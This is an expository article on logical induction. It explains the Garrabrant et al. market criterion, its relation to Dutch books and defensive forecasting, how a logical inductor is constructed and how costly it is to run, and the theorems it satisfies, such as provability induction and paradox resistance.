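The criterion resembles Ramsey and de Finetti's ban on Dutch books, which are sets of bets certain to lose money. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states the condition in a form close to the definition of net worth. Let c be the list of a person's probabilities, w the list of truth values in a world, and S the number of bets on each claim. The bets form a Dutch book if S · (w − c) < 0 in every world that the person considers possible. A trader takes the other side of the bets, so the value of the trader's order is the same expression with the opposite sign. An order with a positive value in every plausible world is therefore a Dutch book against that day's prices.

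Dutch book arguments differ in which worlds they count as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the probability axioms usually give probability 1 only to the truths of propositional logic, such as "A or not A", but that some versions extend this to every logical truth. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that a person is incoherent only if the bets they accept would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. On that view, a bookmaker who has calculated that a digit of pi is a 4 has no Dutch book against someone who pays 10 cents for a ticket on 7, because "the digit is a 7" is true under some interpretation. The logical induction criterion also starts with a permissive set of worlds, but the set shrinks as the deductive process lists theorems.

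De Finetti's standard also ignores how hard it was for the bookmaker to find the bets. *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments*, a forum post, describes logical uncertainty as designing a quick probability function to predict the result of a slower computation. A bookmaker winning 10 cents on one digit does not violate the logical induction criterion. To exploit the market, the bookmaker would need a polynomial-time method that keeps finding profitable bets as the digits get harder to compute.

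Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe the criterion as a weakening of the requirement to avoid Dutch books. It is weaker in that it allows any number of sure losses, as long as they do not add up to unlimited gains for some quick trader. But it is stricter than de Finetti's requirement in another respect, because a Dutch book must make money in every world, whereas an exploiting trader's losses need only be limited in every world and its gains unlimited in some.

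The difference matters for a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute. Suppose its price falls towards 0. A trader spends 50 cents when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on, buying at least one share each time. It never spends more than $1, but in worlds where the sentence is true, the value of its shares grows without limit. The trader loses its dollar if the sentence is false, so this is not a Dutch book. Coherence alone would permit a probability of 0, but the logical induction criterion does not allow the price to approach 0.

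### Weaker and universal versions

Because of the ban on underpricing, a market whose prices never change is always exploitable, even if the prices are coherent. The argument, from the forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, uses sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute, arranged in levels. Level m has 2^m sentences, and the theory proves that exactly one of them is true. Each can be thought of as giving one possibility for the first m digits of an unknown string of 0s and 1s.

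1. The prices on each level must add up to 1, since otherwise a trader could profit as in the example of the two claims.
2. At least one sentence on level m therefore costs no more than 1/2^m dollars.
3. A trader goes through the sentences level by level. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it can never lose more than $1.
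4. On level 10, at least one of its orders buys 1,024 shares or more. In a plausible world they are worth at least $1,024. The levels continue forever, so its possible gains have no limit.

A logical inductor's prices converge to a coherent limit. The limiting prices never change, so they would fail the criterion even if a program could compute them, which none can. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* concludes that the criterion appears too strong, because it restricts how prices move on the way to the limit as well as the limit itself.

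The post proposes two stricter definitions of exploitation. The first requires that the worlds in which the trader's gains are unlimited have positive total probability. The second requires that the trader's net worth tend to infinity, since the trader in the argument is down a dollar most of the time and only occasionally has a large possible gain.

Neither change alone seems to be enough. If all the sentences on a level have the same price, every plausible world makes one of them true, so the trader's net worth spikes on every level in every world, and its unlimited gains have probability 1. A reply to the post sketches a trader that satisfies the requirement that net worth tend to infinity. This trader buys longer and longer conjunctions, choosing the n-th so that a share costs at most 1/2^n dollars and spending 1/2^n dollars on it. It spends $1 in total and gets at least one share of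 each conjunction. In a world where all the conjunctions are true, its net worth grows without limit.

A constant market can satisfy a version that combines both changes, if its prices are coherent and the worlds' probabilities are taken from them. Every order is then a fair bet, so a trader's average net worth over all worlds, weighted by these probabilities, is always 0. Suppose the trader can lose at most $1. On any day, the worlds in which it is ahead by $99 or more can have a total probability of at most 1%, because otherwise the average would be above 0. If its net worth tended to infinity in worlds with a total probability of 5%, then on some day it would be ahead by at least $99 in worlds with a total probability of nearly 5%, which would exceed the 1% limit. The same argument works for any positive probability, so no trader can exploit the market in this weaker sense.

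Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. In a later online discussion, one participant called the result puzzling but far from damning. People expect beliefs to move towards a state of maximal knowledge, so it is strange if that final state counts as irrational. But logical inductors do meet this expectation in another sense, because they come to trust their future opinions more than their present ones. The participant also reported unpublished work on a weaker criterion that constant markets can satisfy, and credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof of its main result.

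That result concerns universal markets. The original criterion applies to one deductive process at a time, so it allows a market designed with advance knowledge of everything that process will list. A universal method sets prices from what the process has listed so far, and must satisfy the criterion for every deductive process. No constant market can do this, because if one process lists a sentence and another lists its negation, the sentence's final price should be 1 for the first process and 0 for the second.

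According to the unpublished result, any method that satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one. The weaker criterion would then admit new markets only if someone tailored them to a particular process. On this view, *Logical Induction* should have defined its criterion to require success on every deductive process, because a predictor that already knows what its process will list doesn't need to learn it. But the participant stated the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions.

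## How can such a predictor be built, and what does it cost to run?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing a program that produces one for any deductive process. Each day the program merges a growing number of traders into one large trader, works out how that trader's order would depend on the day's prices, then searches for prices at which the order can gain almost nothing. The program has an advantage because it chooses the prices after the traders provide formulas that give their orders for every possible set of prices.

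### Prices that leave nothing to gain

For example, a market in a single sentence might have two traders. At price p, the first orders 2(0.8 − p) shares and the second orders 0.2 − p, where a negative number means a sale. The first therefore buys at any price below 80 cents, and the second sells at any price above 20 cents. Together they order 1.8 − 3p shares, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price the first buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells 0.4, so their combined order gains nothing whether the sentence is true or false.

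With only one sentence, such a price always exists. The traders' combined order changes continuously with the price, so if it is positive at one price and negative at another, it is zero somewhere in between. If the traders buy at every price, the program sets the price at $1, because nobody can profit from a share bought for $1. If they sell at every price, it sets the price at $0.

With several sentences, a trader's order for one may depend on the price of another. Suppose the price of A is p, the price of B is q, and a trader orders q − 0.5 shares in A and 0.5 − p shares in B. Changing the price of A does not change the order for A, so the program cannot set prices one sentence at a time. Both orders are zero only when p and q are both 0.5.

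L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for any finite number of sentences. It states that a continuous function from a solid cube into itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is. The prices of k sentences are the coordinates of a point in a k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues apply the theorem to a function that changes each price by the size of the order:

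new price = old price + number of shares ordered, cut off at 0 and 1.

This function leaves a price unchanged only if the trader's order for that sentence is zero, or the trader is buying at $1 or selling at $0. None of these orders can make money in any world. The theorem applies only to continuous functions, which is why the criterion requires continuous orders.

Brouwer's theorem does not show how to find the fixed point, and repeating the adjustment may never reach it. If the price in the first example starts at 0.5, the two traders order 0.3 shares and the price moves to 0.8. It then moves to 0.2, to 1 and to 0, and alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

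The program therefore searches by brute force. It goes through the finite lists of fractional prices one at a time and calculates what the order would gain at those prices under every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. On day n, it accepts the first list at which the order gains no more than 1/2^n dollars under any combination.

The program needs this tolerance because the exact prices may not be fractions. For example, a trader who orders 0.5 − p² shares at price p stops buying only when p reaches the square root of 0.5 (0.70710...), which is not a fraction. At a price of 0.7, the trader buys 0.01 shares and can gain 0.3 cents, which is within the tolerance through day 8. On day 9 the tolerance falls below 0.2 cents, and the program needs a closer price, such as 0.707. Because the order changes continuously with the price, some fraction is always close enough, so the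 search always ends. The tolerances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to $1, so the trader can never be more than $1 ahead in any world.

### Budgets

A market that loses no money to the combined trader can still lose money to one of the traders that make it up. Suppose the two traders in the first example bet on a new sentence every day, all the sentences are true, and the deductive process lists each one a day later. At 60 cents, the first trader makes 16 cents a day and the second loses the same amount. Their combined order is always zero, so the program would keep the price at 60 cents and the first trader would exploit the market.

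To prevent this, the program gives each trader a budget. Before it combines the orders, it shrinks any order that could take a trader's losses past the budget in some plausible world. Let M be the money the trader has left in a given world and L the amount that the day's order would lose there. The program multiplies the order by the smallest value of

1 / max(1, L/M)

across all plausible worlds. It cancels all of a trader's later orders once the trader's original strategy would have used up the budget. The factor varies continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's theorem still applies.

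Suppose each of the two traders has a budget of $1. After six days the second has lost 96 cents. On day 7 it can risk only 4 cents more, so its order shrinks to about 28% of its normal size, and the price at which the two orders cancel rises to about 73 cents. From day 8 the second trader can no longer trade, and the price is 80 cents, at which the first trader no longer buys. The first trader has made exactly $1, all from the second.

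The program uses proved statements only in this budgeting step. The price search checks every combination of truth values, including those the deductive process has ruled out, but the budgets depend on which worlds are still plausible. The trader in the earlier example buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day, at 50 cents until the process lists the sentence on day 10. With a budget of $4, it runs out of money after day 8. With a budget of $5, it is still trading on day 10, and from then on its purchases carry no risk. Traders who sell the sentence for less than $1 now lose money in every plausible world. As their budgets run out, the price rises towards $1.

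Traders make the prices of A and "not A" add up to $1 by profiting from any gap. The program has no rule that requires this, and the traders have no information about what A means. The program receives the deductive process's output only as a series of statements such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". In slides on the result, Andrew Critch, a coauthor of *Logical Induction*, concludes that a powerful method of balancing bets can and must learn to imitate the rules of deduction that settle those bets.

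### Combining all the traders

The last step is to include every efficiently computable trader. No program can pick out the polynomial-time programs from a list of all programs, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard method of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the trader for a given pair runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid order by then, the trader places it, and otherwise does nothing. Every trader on the list therefore runs in polynomial time, and every efficiently computable trader appears at least once.

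Trader number k starts trading on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. Nobody can tell in advance how much a trader needs to risk, so the program includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It multiplies the orders from trader k's copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b), then adds up the results for all the copies. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but budgets above some level are too large to have affected any of its orders so far. The copies with those budgets all place the same orders before the multiplication, so the program can add them in one step.

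After this scaling, a copy with budget b can lose at most b/2^(k+b) dollars. These amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets, so the combined trader can lose at most $2.

The proof that no trader exploits this market compares a single trader with the combined one. Suppose trader 3 exploits the market and never risks more than $7. From day 3 on, its copy with a budget of $8 places the same orders, scaled down by 2^11, or 2,048. The rest of the combined trader can lose at most $2. If the copy's possible gains before scaling reach $1 million in some world, the combined trader is ahead by at least about $486 in that world ($1,000,000/2,048 − $2). Since trader 3's possible gains have no limit, neither do the combined trader's. But the program chooses prices at which the combined trader is never more than $1 ahead in any world. So trader 3 cannot exploit the market, and the same argument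 applies to every other trader on the list.

The comparison also prevents the copy of trader k with budget b from ever being ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before scaling. This limit is $6,144 for trader 3 with a budget of $8, and about $7.6 × 10^30 for trader 100 with a budget of $1. The proof works for any order of the list, but a trader far down the list would have almost no effect on prices for a very long time.

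Each day, the program sets prices only for the finitely many sentences that the combined trader might order, and gives all other sentences a price of 0. Goldbach's conjecture may therefore have a price of 0 on day 5 because no active trader has an order for it yet. This does not violate the criterion, because some trader will eventually bet on the sentence, and errors on finitely many days do not count.

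### Defensive forecasting

Statisticians had used the same idea for ordinary forecasts about a decade earlier. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game in which a forecaster predicts a series of yes-or-no events and a gambler, called Skeptic, bets against the forecasts. In each round, Skeptic first announces a continuous function S(p), the size of the bet at each possible forecast p. The forecaster then chooses p, and the event happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0). Skeptic's capital changes by

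S(p) × (y − p).

When the market trades only one logical sentence, the forecaster can ensure that this capital never grows. It chooses a p at which S(p) is zero, or p = 1 if S is always positive, or p = 0 if S is always negative.

The result turns a test of forecasts into a method of forecasting. The forecaster takes a betting strategy that would make Skeptic rich if the forecasts had some fault, and chooses forecasts that defeat it. The forecasts are then free of that fault, whatever happens. But their quality depends on the test. If the test only compares the average forecast with the average outcome, the method forecasts 1 whenever events have so far happened more often than forecast, and 0 when less often. This keeps the running totals of forecasts and outcomes within 1 of each other, but the forecasts are useless. Vovk and colleagues therefore use bets that depend on how accurate earlier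 forecasts close to p were. A logical inductor has to pass every test that a polynomial-time trader can carry out.

Their algorithm, K29, finds the right p by repeatedly halving an interval. In the two-trader example, it would try 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, then 0.5625, approaching 0.6. Ten halvings locate p to within about a thousandth. Vovk and colleagues ran K29 on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, and compared it with Laplace's rule, which roughly predicts the proportion of ones so far. On the random bits, the two gave almost the same forecasts. When the zeros began, K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule would still give about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, K29's forecasts rose but paused near 50% on the way.

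The halving method works because a single price can only be too high or too low. The mathematics is harder when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* calls the yes-or-no case "mathematically trivial" and uses a more general fixed-point theorem for the other cases. *Predictions as statements and decisions* connects the approach to an earlier lemma by Leonid Levin about tests of randomness, and credits Takemura with the first version for this kind of game in 2004.

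Vovk and colleagues also discuss a counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%. It works like the sentence S_n, which is true if its own price is below 50 cents. K29-style forecasts for such events approach 50%, and an observer who can read them only to a limited precision cannot show that they are biased. The forecaster can also choose forecasts at random, so that Skeptic cannot know the exact forecast in advance, and then Skeptic's bets need not be continuous. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Vovk derives this version from the continuous one by smoothing Skeptic's bets, and shows that for yes-or-no events the forecaster needs to choose between at most two values. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a similar option for their market, in which traders see truth values drawn at random according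 to the prices instead of the prices themselves.

In Vovk and colleagues' game, each event is settled before the next forecast, so Skeptic's capital is always a definite number. A market in mathematical sentences has many open bets at once, and the theory never settles some of them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore had to define losses and budgets across all plausible worlds and set the prices of many related sentences together.

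### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime". They give no formula for it because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and the order in which it lists fractions, and their proof doesn't specify either order. They chose their definitions to make the theory clear and did not try to make the algorithm fast.

With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, the program may have to check 101^10 (about 10^20) possible price lists, each against 1,024 combinations of truth values. Each additional sentence multiplies this work by 202. The tolerance for the combined order's gain also halves every day, falling to about 10^-15 dollars by day 50, so whole cents soon become too coarse. The formulas get longer too, because the budget factor contains a trader's order once for every combination it has to cover.

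The program cannot skip any of this work to answer one question sooner, because the prices on day 100 depend on all the prices of the previous 99 days. There is also no obvious way to direct the computation towards, say, Goldbach's conjecture.

A better search could reduce the running time, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time, because traders could then compute its prices in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off among logical inductors between how long a day's prices take to compute and how quickly the prices settle. They leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem, but prove that no computable function can bound how long the prices of theorems take to approach $1.

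The amount of computation also depends on which traders the market has to withstand. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the same construction works with linear-time traders, whose running time grows in proportion to n. The resulting market would lack some of the guarantees, because it would miss patterns that take longer to detect.

Waiting is another way to get protection against more powerful traders. An ordinary logical inductor withstands exponential-time traders on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, but the fifth such day is day 4,294,967,296. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* also points out that a market that withstands exponential-time traders on those days may not be a logical inductor, and its prices on the days between may not even converge.

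### Software and cheaper variants

*Logical induction in Python*, a small open-source package, implements the algorithm and is written for simplicity rather than efficiency. The user supplies a trading strategy with each new observation, which replaces the algorithm's list of all traders, and the package finds prices that this strategy and the earlier ones cannot exploit.

The package's demonstration makes two updates. The first gives "the sky is blue" a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a probability of 0, although the first claim implies the second. The second update swaps the two probabilities. The market has too few traders to correct such contradictions.

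Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest a variant that needs less computation. It would cover a limited area of reasoning, use only constant-time and linear-time traders, and replace the brute-force search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves an answer in small steps. Small steps work in the example of the two traders. If the price starts at 0.5 and each step changes it by a tenth of the order, it is within 0.01 of 0.6 after seven steps. But for the trader who bets on A according to the price of B, and on B according to the price of A, the same steps make the prices circle the solution and slowly move away from it. A practical version would need a method that handles such cases, or traders that rarely produce them.

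Garrabrant and colleagues write that it "remains to be tested" whether this variant would learn logical patterns well. No test appears to have been published since.

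## What does a logical inductor get right before it has a proof?

If a polynomial-time trader could keep profiting from a pattern in which statements are true, a logical inductor's prices come to reflect that pattern, often long before the deductive process settles the statements. Garrabrant and colleagues prove dozens of theorems of this kind. Most of the proofs suppose that a market lacks some property and describe a polynomial-time trader that would exploit that market. The theorems therefore hold for every logical inductor over a consistent theory, whichever program produces the prices.

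Some of the theorems are about the limit of a single sentence's price, and others are about the price on day n of the nth sentence in an infinite sequence.

### Convergence and coherence in the limit

The price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of Goldbach's conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents a round and never risking more than 40 cents. With infinitely many rounds, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any two fixed prices, so the swings must die out.

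In the full proof, the trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so it starts buying below 45 cents and holds a full share by 40, then starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. It still makes at least 10 cents a round. The trader must also keep count of its shares. If it bought one on every cheap day, it might hold 10 shares in one round, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after. Every round would be profitable, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not exploit the market.

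The limit prices are also coherent, because any violation of the probability axioms, or any theorem priced below $1, would allow a risk-free profit. Suppose the theory rules out A and B both being true, but the limit prices of A, B and "A or B" are 30, 40 and 60 cents. Once the deductive process has established that A and B can't both be true, a trader can buy "A or B" for 60 cents and sell A and B for a total of 70 cents each day. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 10 cents each time.

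A logical inductor's prices converge for every sentence in the language and are coherent in the limit, but these guarantees don't bound how long either takes. The approximation to Demski's prior also has a coherent limit. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main appeal of logical inductors is how they price sentences before proofs are found.

### Provability induction

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be a sequence of theorems, and suppose that a program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n. The provability induction theorem states that

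P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows,

however long the proofs are. If the theory refutes every sentence in the sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory cannot prove that it does so on all of them. Let φ_n be the claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. One can prove each φ_n by running the program on that input. Suppose this takes so long that the deductive process settles φ_n only on day 2^n. For φ_100, that day's number has 31 digits. But φ_n is short and easy to write, so the theorem applies, and for all large enough n the price of φ_n is close to $1 by day n.

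The proof uses a patient trader like the one in the example of the two claims. When φ_n costs less than 95 cents on day n, the trader buys one share, then buys no more until that share is worth $1 in every plausible world. If φ_n cost less than 95 cents on day n for infinitely many n, the trader would make at least 5 cents infinitely many times and exploit the market. So the price is below 95 cents on only finitely many of these days, and the same argument works for any other price below $1.

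The inductor can learn that the sequence consists of theorems without being given this as input. As the early sentences are proved, traders who bet on the sequence gain at the expense of those who bet against it.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produces claims without proofs, and Hardy checks them slowly. After enough of them turn out to be true, Hardy starts to trust new ones that he cannot yet check. But the theorem covers only a Ramanujan who makes at most finitely many mistakes. For a source that is right nine times out of ten, the guarantees about calibration and statistical patterns apply instead.

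#### What "timely" means

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns probabilities p_1, p_2, ... to the sentences φ_1, φ_2, ... in a timely manner if the difference between P_n(φ_n) and p_n tends to 0. In other words, for every margin of error ε there is a day N after which

|P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε.

The definition puts no limit on N, so "timely" means only that the inductor eventually keeps pace with the sequence, however long it takes to pick up the pattern.

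The pairing of the nth sentence with the nth day is somewhat arbitrary. If a program can list the whole sequence efficiently, it can also list every second sentence, or the sentences numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Provability induction applies to these sequences too, so the inductor eventually keeps up with two new sentences a day, or with sentence n² on day n. Since 10^n takes only about n digits to write, the claims about the slow program on inputs 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also form an efficiently computable sequence. From some day on, the inductor is nearly certain of the claim about input 10^n by day n.

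The persistence of knowledge theorem guarantees that the price also stays high between day n and the proof. If the limit prices of an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n approach efficiently computable probabilities p_n, then for large n the price of φ_n stays close to p_n from day n onward.

The preemptive learning theorem covers sequences whose limit prices follow no efficiently computable pattern. For any efficiently computable sequence,

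lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (highest price of φ_n on day n or later),

where "lim inf" is the lowest level that the values keep returning to or approaching as n grows. Suppose that the price of every φ_n eventually reaches at least 70 cents. Then it cannot keep starting at 60 cents on day n, because a trader could buy at 60 and sell at 70. A matching equation holds for the lowest later price. So if the inductor is going to adopt a pattern eventually, it adopts it by day n for large n.

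Provability induction applies only to sequences in which the theory proves every sentence or refutes every sentence. It does not cover the sequence of claims "the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7", because some of these are presumably true and others false. The sentences that state the correct digits are all theorems, but provability induction covers that sequence only if a program can find the 10^n-th digit in time polynomial in n.

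### Relations between statements

Even when an inductor cannot tell which of several statements is true, its prices can reflect how the statements are related. For the slow program, let A_n, B_n and C_n be the claims that it outputs 0, 1 and 2 on input n. Exactly one of them is true, so

P_n(A_n) + P_n(B_n) + P_n(C_n) → 1.

This extends the earlier example of two claims for 90 cents to three claims. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the result for any fixed number of efficiently computable sequences of sentences, provided that for each n the theory proves that exactly one of the nth sentences is true.

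The affine coherence theorem extends this to other linear relations between truth values. Suppose that whenever a helper program reports an error on input n, the slow program outputs 0. Then for large n, the price of "the slow program outputs 0" on day n is at least about as high as the price of "the helper reports an error". The theory must prove the relation for each n but need not prove the general rule.

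Another example has groups of seven statements, exactly three of which are true. The inductor's prices for each group come to add up to about $3, even if it can't yet tell which three are true. If nothing distinguishes the statements, each might cost about 43 cents. If the deductive process then refutes one, the other six must cost 50 cents on average. Evidence about one statement therefore changes the prices of the others before the deductive process settles them.

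The theorem covers relations that a program can write down in polynomial time, and the coefficients may depend continuously on the market's prices. But the absolute values of each relation's coefficients must add up to no more than some fixed bound. This excludes, for example, a series of lists in which the nth list has n statements and exactly one of them is true. Dividing the relation by n would satisfy the bound, but the theorem would then control only the average price on each list, and the prices could still add up to $2 or more.

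These results show that a logical inductor meets the older standard of inductive coherence, which Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others had proposed. Inductive coherence requires that the price of a contradiction tend to 0, that the sum of the prices of three mutually exclusive and exhaustive claims tend to 1, and that P_n(φ_n) converge whenever each sentence in an efficiently computable sequence implies the next. Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a much stronger notion.

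### Halting programs and consistent theories

No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but a logical inductor can have accurate prices for claims about halting for large classes of programs. The table gives the main results for programs and theories. In each row, a program must be able to write down the nth item in time polynomial in n, and f can be any computable function.

| Sequence | Claim priced on day n | Price tends to |
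|---|---|---|
| Programs that all halt | The nth program halts | 1 |
| Programs that the theory proves never halt | The nth program halts | 0 |
| Programs that never halt, whether or not the theory can prove it | The nth program halts within f(n) steps | 0 |
| One consistent theory, considered every day | It has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer | 1 |
| Inconsistent theories | The nth theory is consistent | 0 |

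These results fit the pattern of provability induction because the theory can prove or refute the claims in every row. If a program halts, running it to the end provides a proof. If it never halts, running it for f(n) steps refutes the claim that it halts within that time. f(n) may be far too large for anyone to complete the run, but the sentence only has to contain a definition of f.

A market could easily satisfy the first row alone by pricing every claim of halting at $1, or the second alone by pricing them all at $0. A logical inductor has to satisfy both, so it must distinguish the two kinds of sequence long before the programs finish running.

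The theory may be unable to prove that a non-halting program never halts. The inductor's probability that the program halts then does not tend to 0, but its probability that the program halts within f(n) steps does, even if f grows faster than any tower of exponentials. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the inductor puts such programs in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that halt after a very long time. None of the rows covers a sequence that mixes halting programs with others in no recognisable order.

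An inductor over Peano arithmetic also becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction from Peano's axioms has at most f(n) symbols. The same holds for stronger theories, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent. A simple program could match this by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction, but it would keep assuming that an inconsistent theory was consistent until it found the contradiction. If someone can efficiently list a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to assign a low probability to the nth theory's consistency by day n, even if that theory's shortest proof of a contradiction is extremely long.

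Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the unlimited claim that it is consistent (assuming that everything it proves about the whole numbers is true), so the probability the inductor assigns to this claim converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Some structures satisfy all the axioms but contain extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of those objects may count as a "proof" of a contradiction. The deductive process never rules these structures out. The inductor can therefore be nearly certain of every finite version of the claim while remaining unsure of the general one. The same applies to the general claim that the slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. This is how a logical inductor avoids the difficulty with the Gaifman condition, which would require certainty about the general claim too.

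### Statements that the theory leaves open

By the non-dogmatism theorem, the limit price of a sentence is below 1 unless the theory proves it, and above 0 unless the theory refutes it. The proof uses the trader described earlier, which spends at most $1 on a sentence as its price falls towards 0. Together with limit coherence, the theorem implies that a sentence has a limit price of exactly 1 if and only if the theory proves it. The theorem applies to every sentence, but it constrains only the limit price.

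How low the limit price can be depends on how hard the sentence is to describe. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print the sentence φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that

P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ))

for every sentence φ that the theory does not refute, where P_∞(φ) is its limit price. Similarly, the limit price of an unprovable sentence is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)). A sentence that takes 20 bits to describe therefore has a minimum about 1,000 times as high as one that takes 30 bits. The constant is the same for all sentences, but it may be extremely small.

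The formula comes from considering a trader with a budget for every sentence. The numbers 2^(−κ(φ)) add up to at most 1 over all sentences, so a trader with $1 can reserve 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ. If the price of φ falls to a thousandth of that amount, the reserved money buys 1,000 shares, which are worth $1,000 in any world where φ is true. If no constant C worked, there would be sentences priced at a millionth of the reserved amount, a billionth, and so on. A trader could then divide its reserves among these levels and have unlimited possible gains from a limited budget.

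Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list a theory's axioms, and the axioms are consistent with the inductor's own theory, then the limit prices of "the first n axioms are all true" stay above some fixed positive number, however large n is. For theories with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, this is a stronger guarantee than a positive price for each axiom. If each axiom had a probability of 50%, independently of the others, the first n axioms would all be true with a probability of 1/2^n, which tends to 0.

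The inductor can therefore treat new axioms as evidence. Its conditional price for A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Early on, this ratio can exceed 100%. If "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%, so the definition caps it at 100%. The conditional prices together still form a logical inductor over the theory with B added. One could start with an inductor over pure logic, condition it on more and more of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and get a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their shorter presentation, conditioning on a sentence can cause problems if the reasoner has already given it an extreme probability.

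#### Predicting observations

An inductor can also predict observations if its language contains symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, ... that the theory has no axioms about. Each symbol can stand for one bit of data, such as whether it rained on a given day. The limit price of a string of bits is its probability before any data have come in.

The benchmark for such predictions is the universal semimeasure M, which comes from Solomonoff's work. Roughly, M(σ) is the probability that the output of a random program begins with the string σ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some constant C > 0,

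P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ)

for every finite string σ. They call this domination, which means that the inductor's limit price is never lower than M by more than a constant factor.

A short program prints ones forever, so M gives every string of n ones at least some fixed positive probability, however large n is, and the inductor's limit prices do the same. These prices can only fall as n grows, but they stay above a fixed positive number, so the ratio of each price to the one before it tends to 1. This ratio is the probability that the next bit is a one, given that all the earlier bits were ones. After a long enough run of ones, the limit prices therefore give a probability close to 1 that the next bit is also a one. If the bits were independent fair coin tosses, this probability would stay at 50%.

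The reverse inequality fails for every constant, because some strings have a much higher probability under the inductor's limit prices than under M. The strings can encode a list of accepted and rejected sentences of arithmetic. The limit prices give a positive probability to the set of all such lists that are complete and consistent with Peano arithmetic. If M did too, a random program would have some chance of producing a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Garrabrant and colleagues say is impossible. However, this compares two ideals that no program can compute, and it doesn't show how well an inductor predicts data on any particular day.

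### Statements about the inductor's own prices

The theory can describe any computation, including the one that produces the market's prices, so some of its sentences are about those prices, such as "on day n, the price of Goldbach's conjecture is between 60 and 70 cents". The introspection theorem covers sequences of such sentences. Suppose the sentences φ_n are efficiently computable, and the bounds a_n and b_n are either efficiently computable or depend continuously on the market's prices. If the price of φ_n on day n is inside the interval from a_n to b_n by at least a small margin, then the price of the sentence "φ_n costs between a_n and b_n on day n" is close to $1 that day. If the price of φ_n is outside the interval by at least a small margin, the price of that sentence is close to $0. Both the margin and the error shrink to 0 as n grows.

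A trader can bet on sentences about the inductor's current prices without repeating the inductor's computation, because it sees the day's prices when it trades. If Goldbach's conjecture costs 65 cents and the sentence "Goldbach's conjecture costs between 60 and 70 cents today" costs only 80, the trader buys the sentence and waits for the deductive process to confirm the computation. The conjecture's price must be some distance inside that range because a trader cannot react sharply at exactly 60 or 70 cents.

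Self-reference could cause trouble here. Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 80 cents". It is like the earlier example with a threshold of 50 cents, and it resembles the liar sentence ("this sentence is false"). The price P_n(χ_n) tends to 80 cents by the paradox resistance theorem, and the same holds for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1 dollar.

If the price were 79 cents or less on infinitely many of these days, a trader could exploit the market by buying, and if it were 81 cents or more, by selling. So the price ends up extremely close to 80 cents. Whether χ_n is true depends on whether the price is slightly above or below 80 cents, but no efficient trader can predict this well enough to profit. To such a trader, the price looks 80% likely to be below 80 cents.

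Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability of less than 80%. If you become confident that you will, your probability should drop, because a probability that high would make the claim false. If you become confident that you won't, it should rise. The only stable answer is so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

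The price of χ_n is near 80 cents only around day n. It moves to $0 or $1 once the deductive process has established what P_n(χ_n) was.

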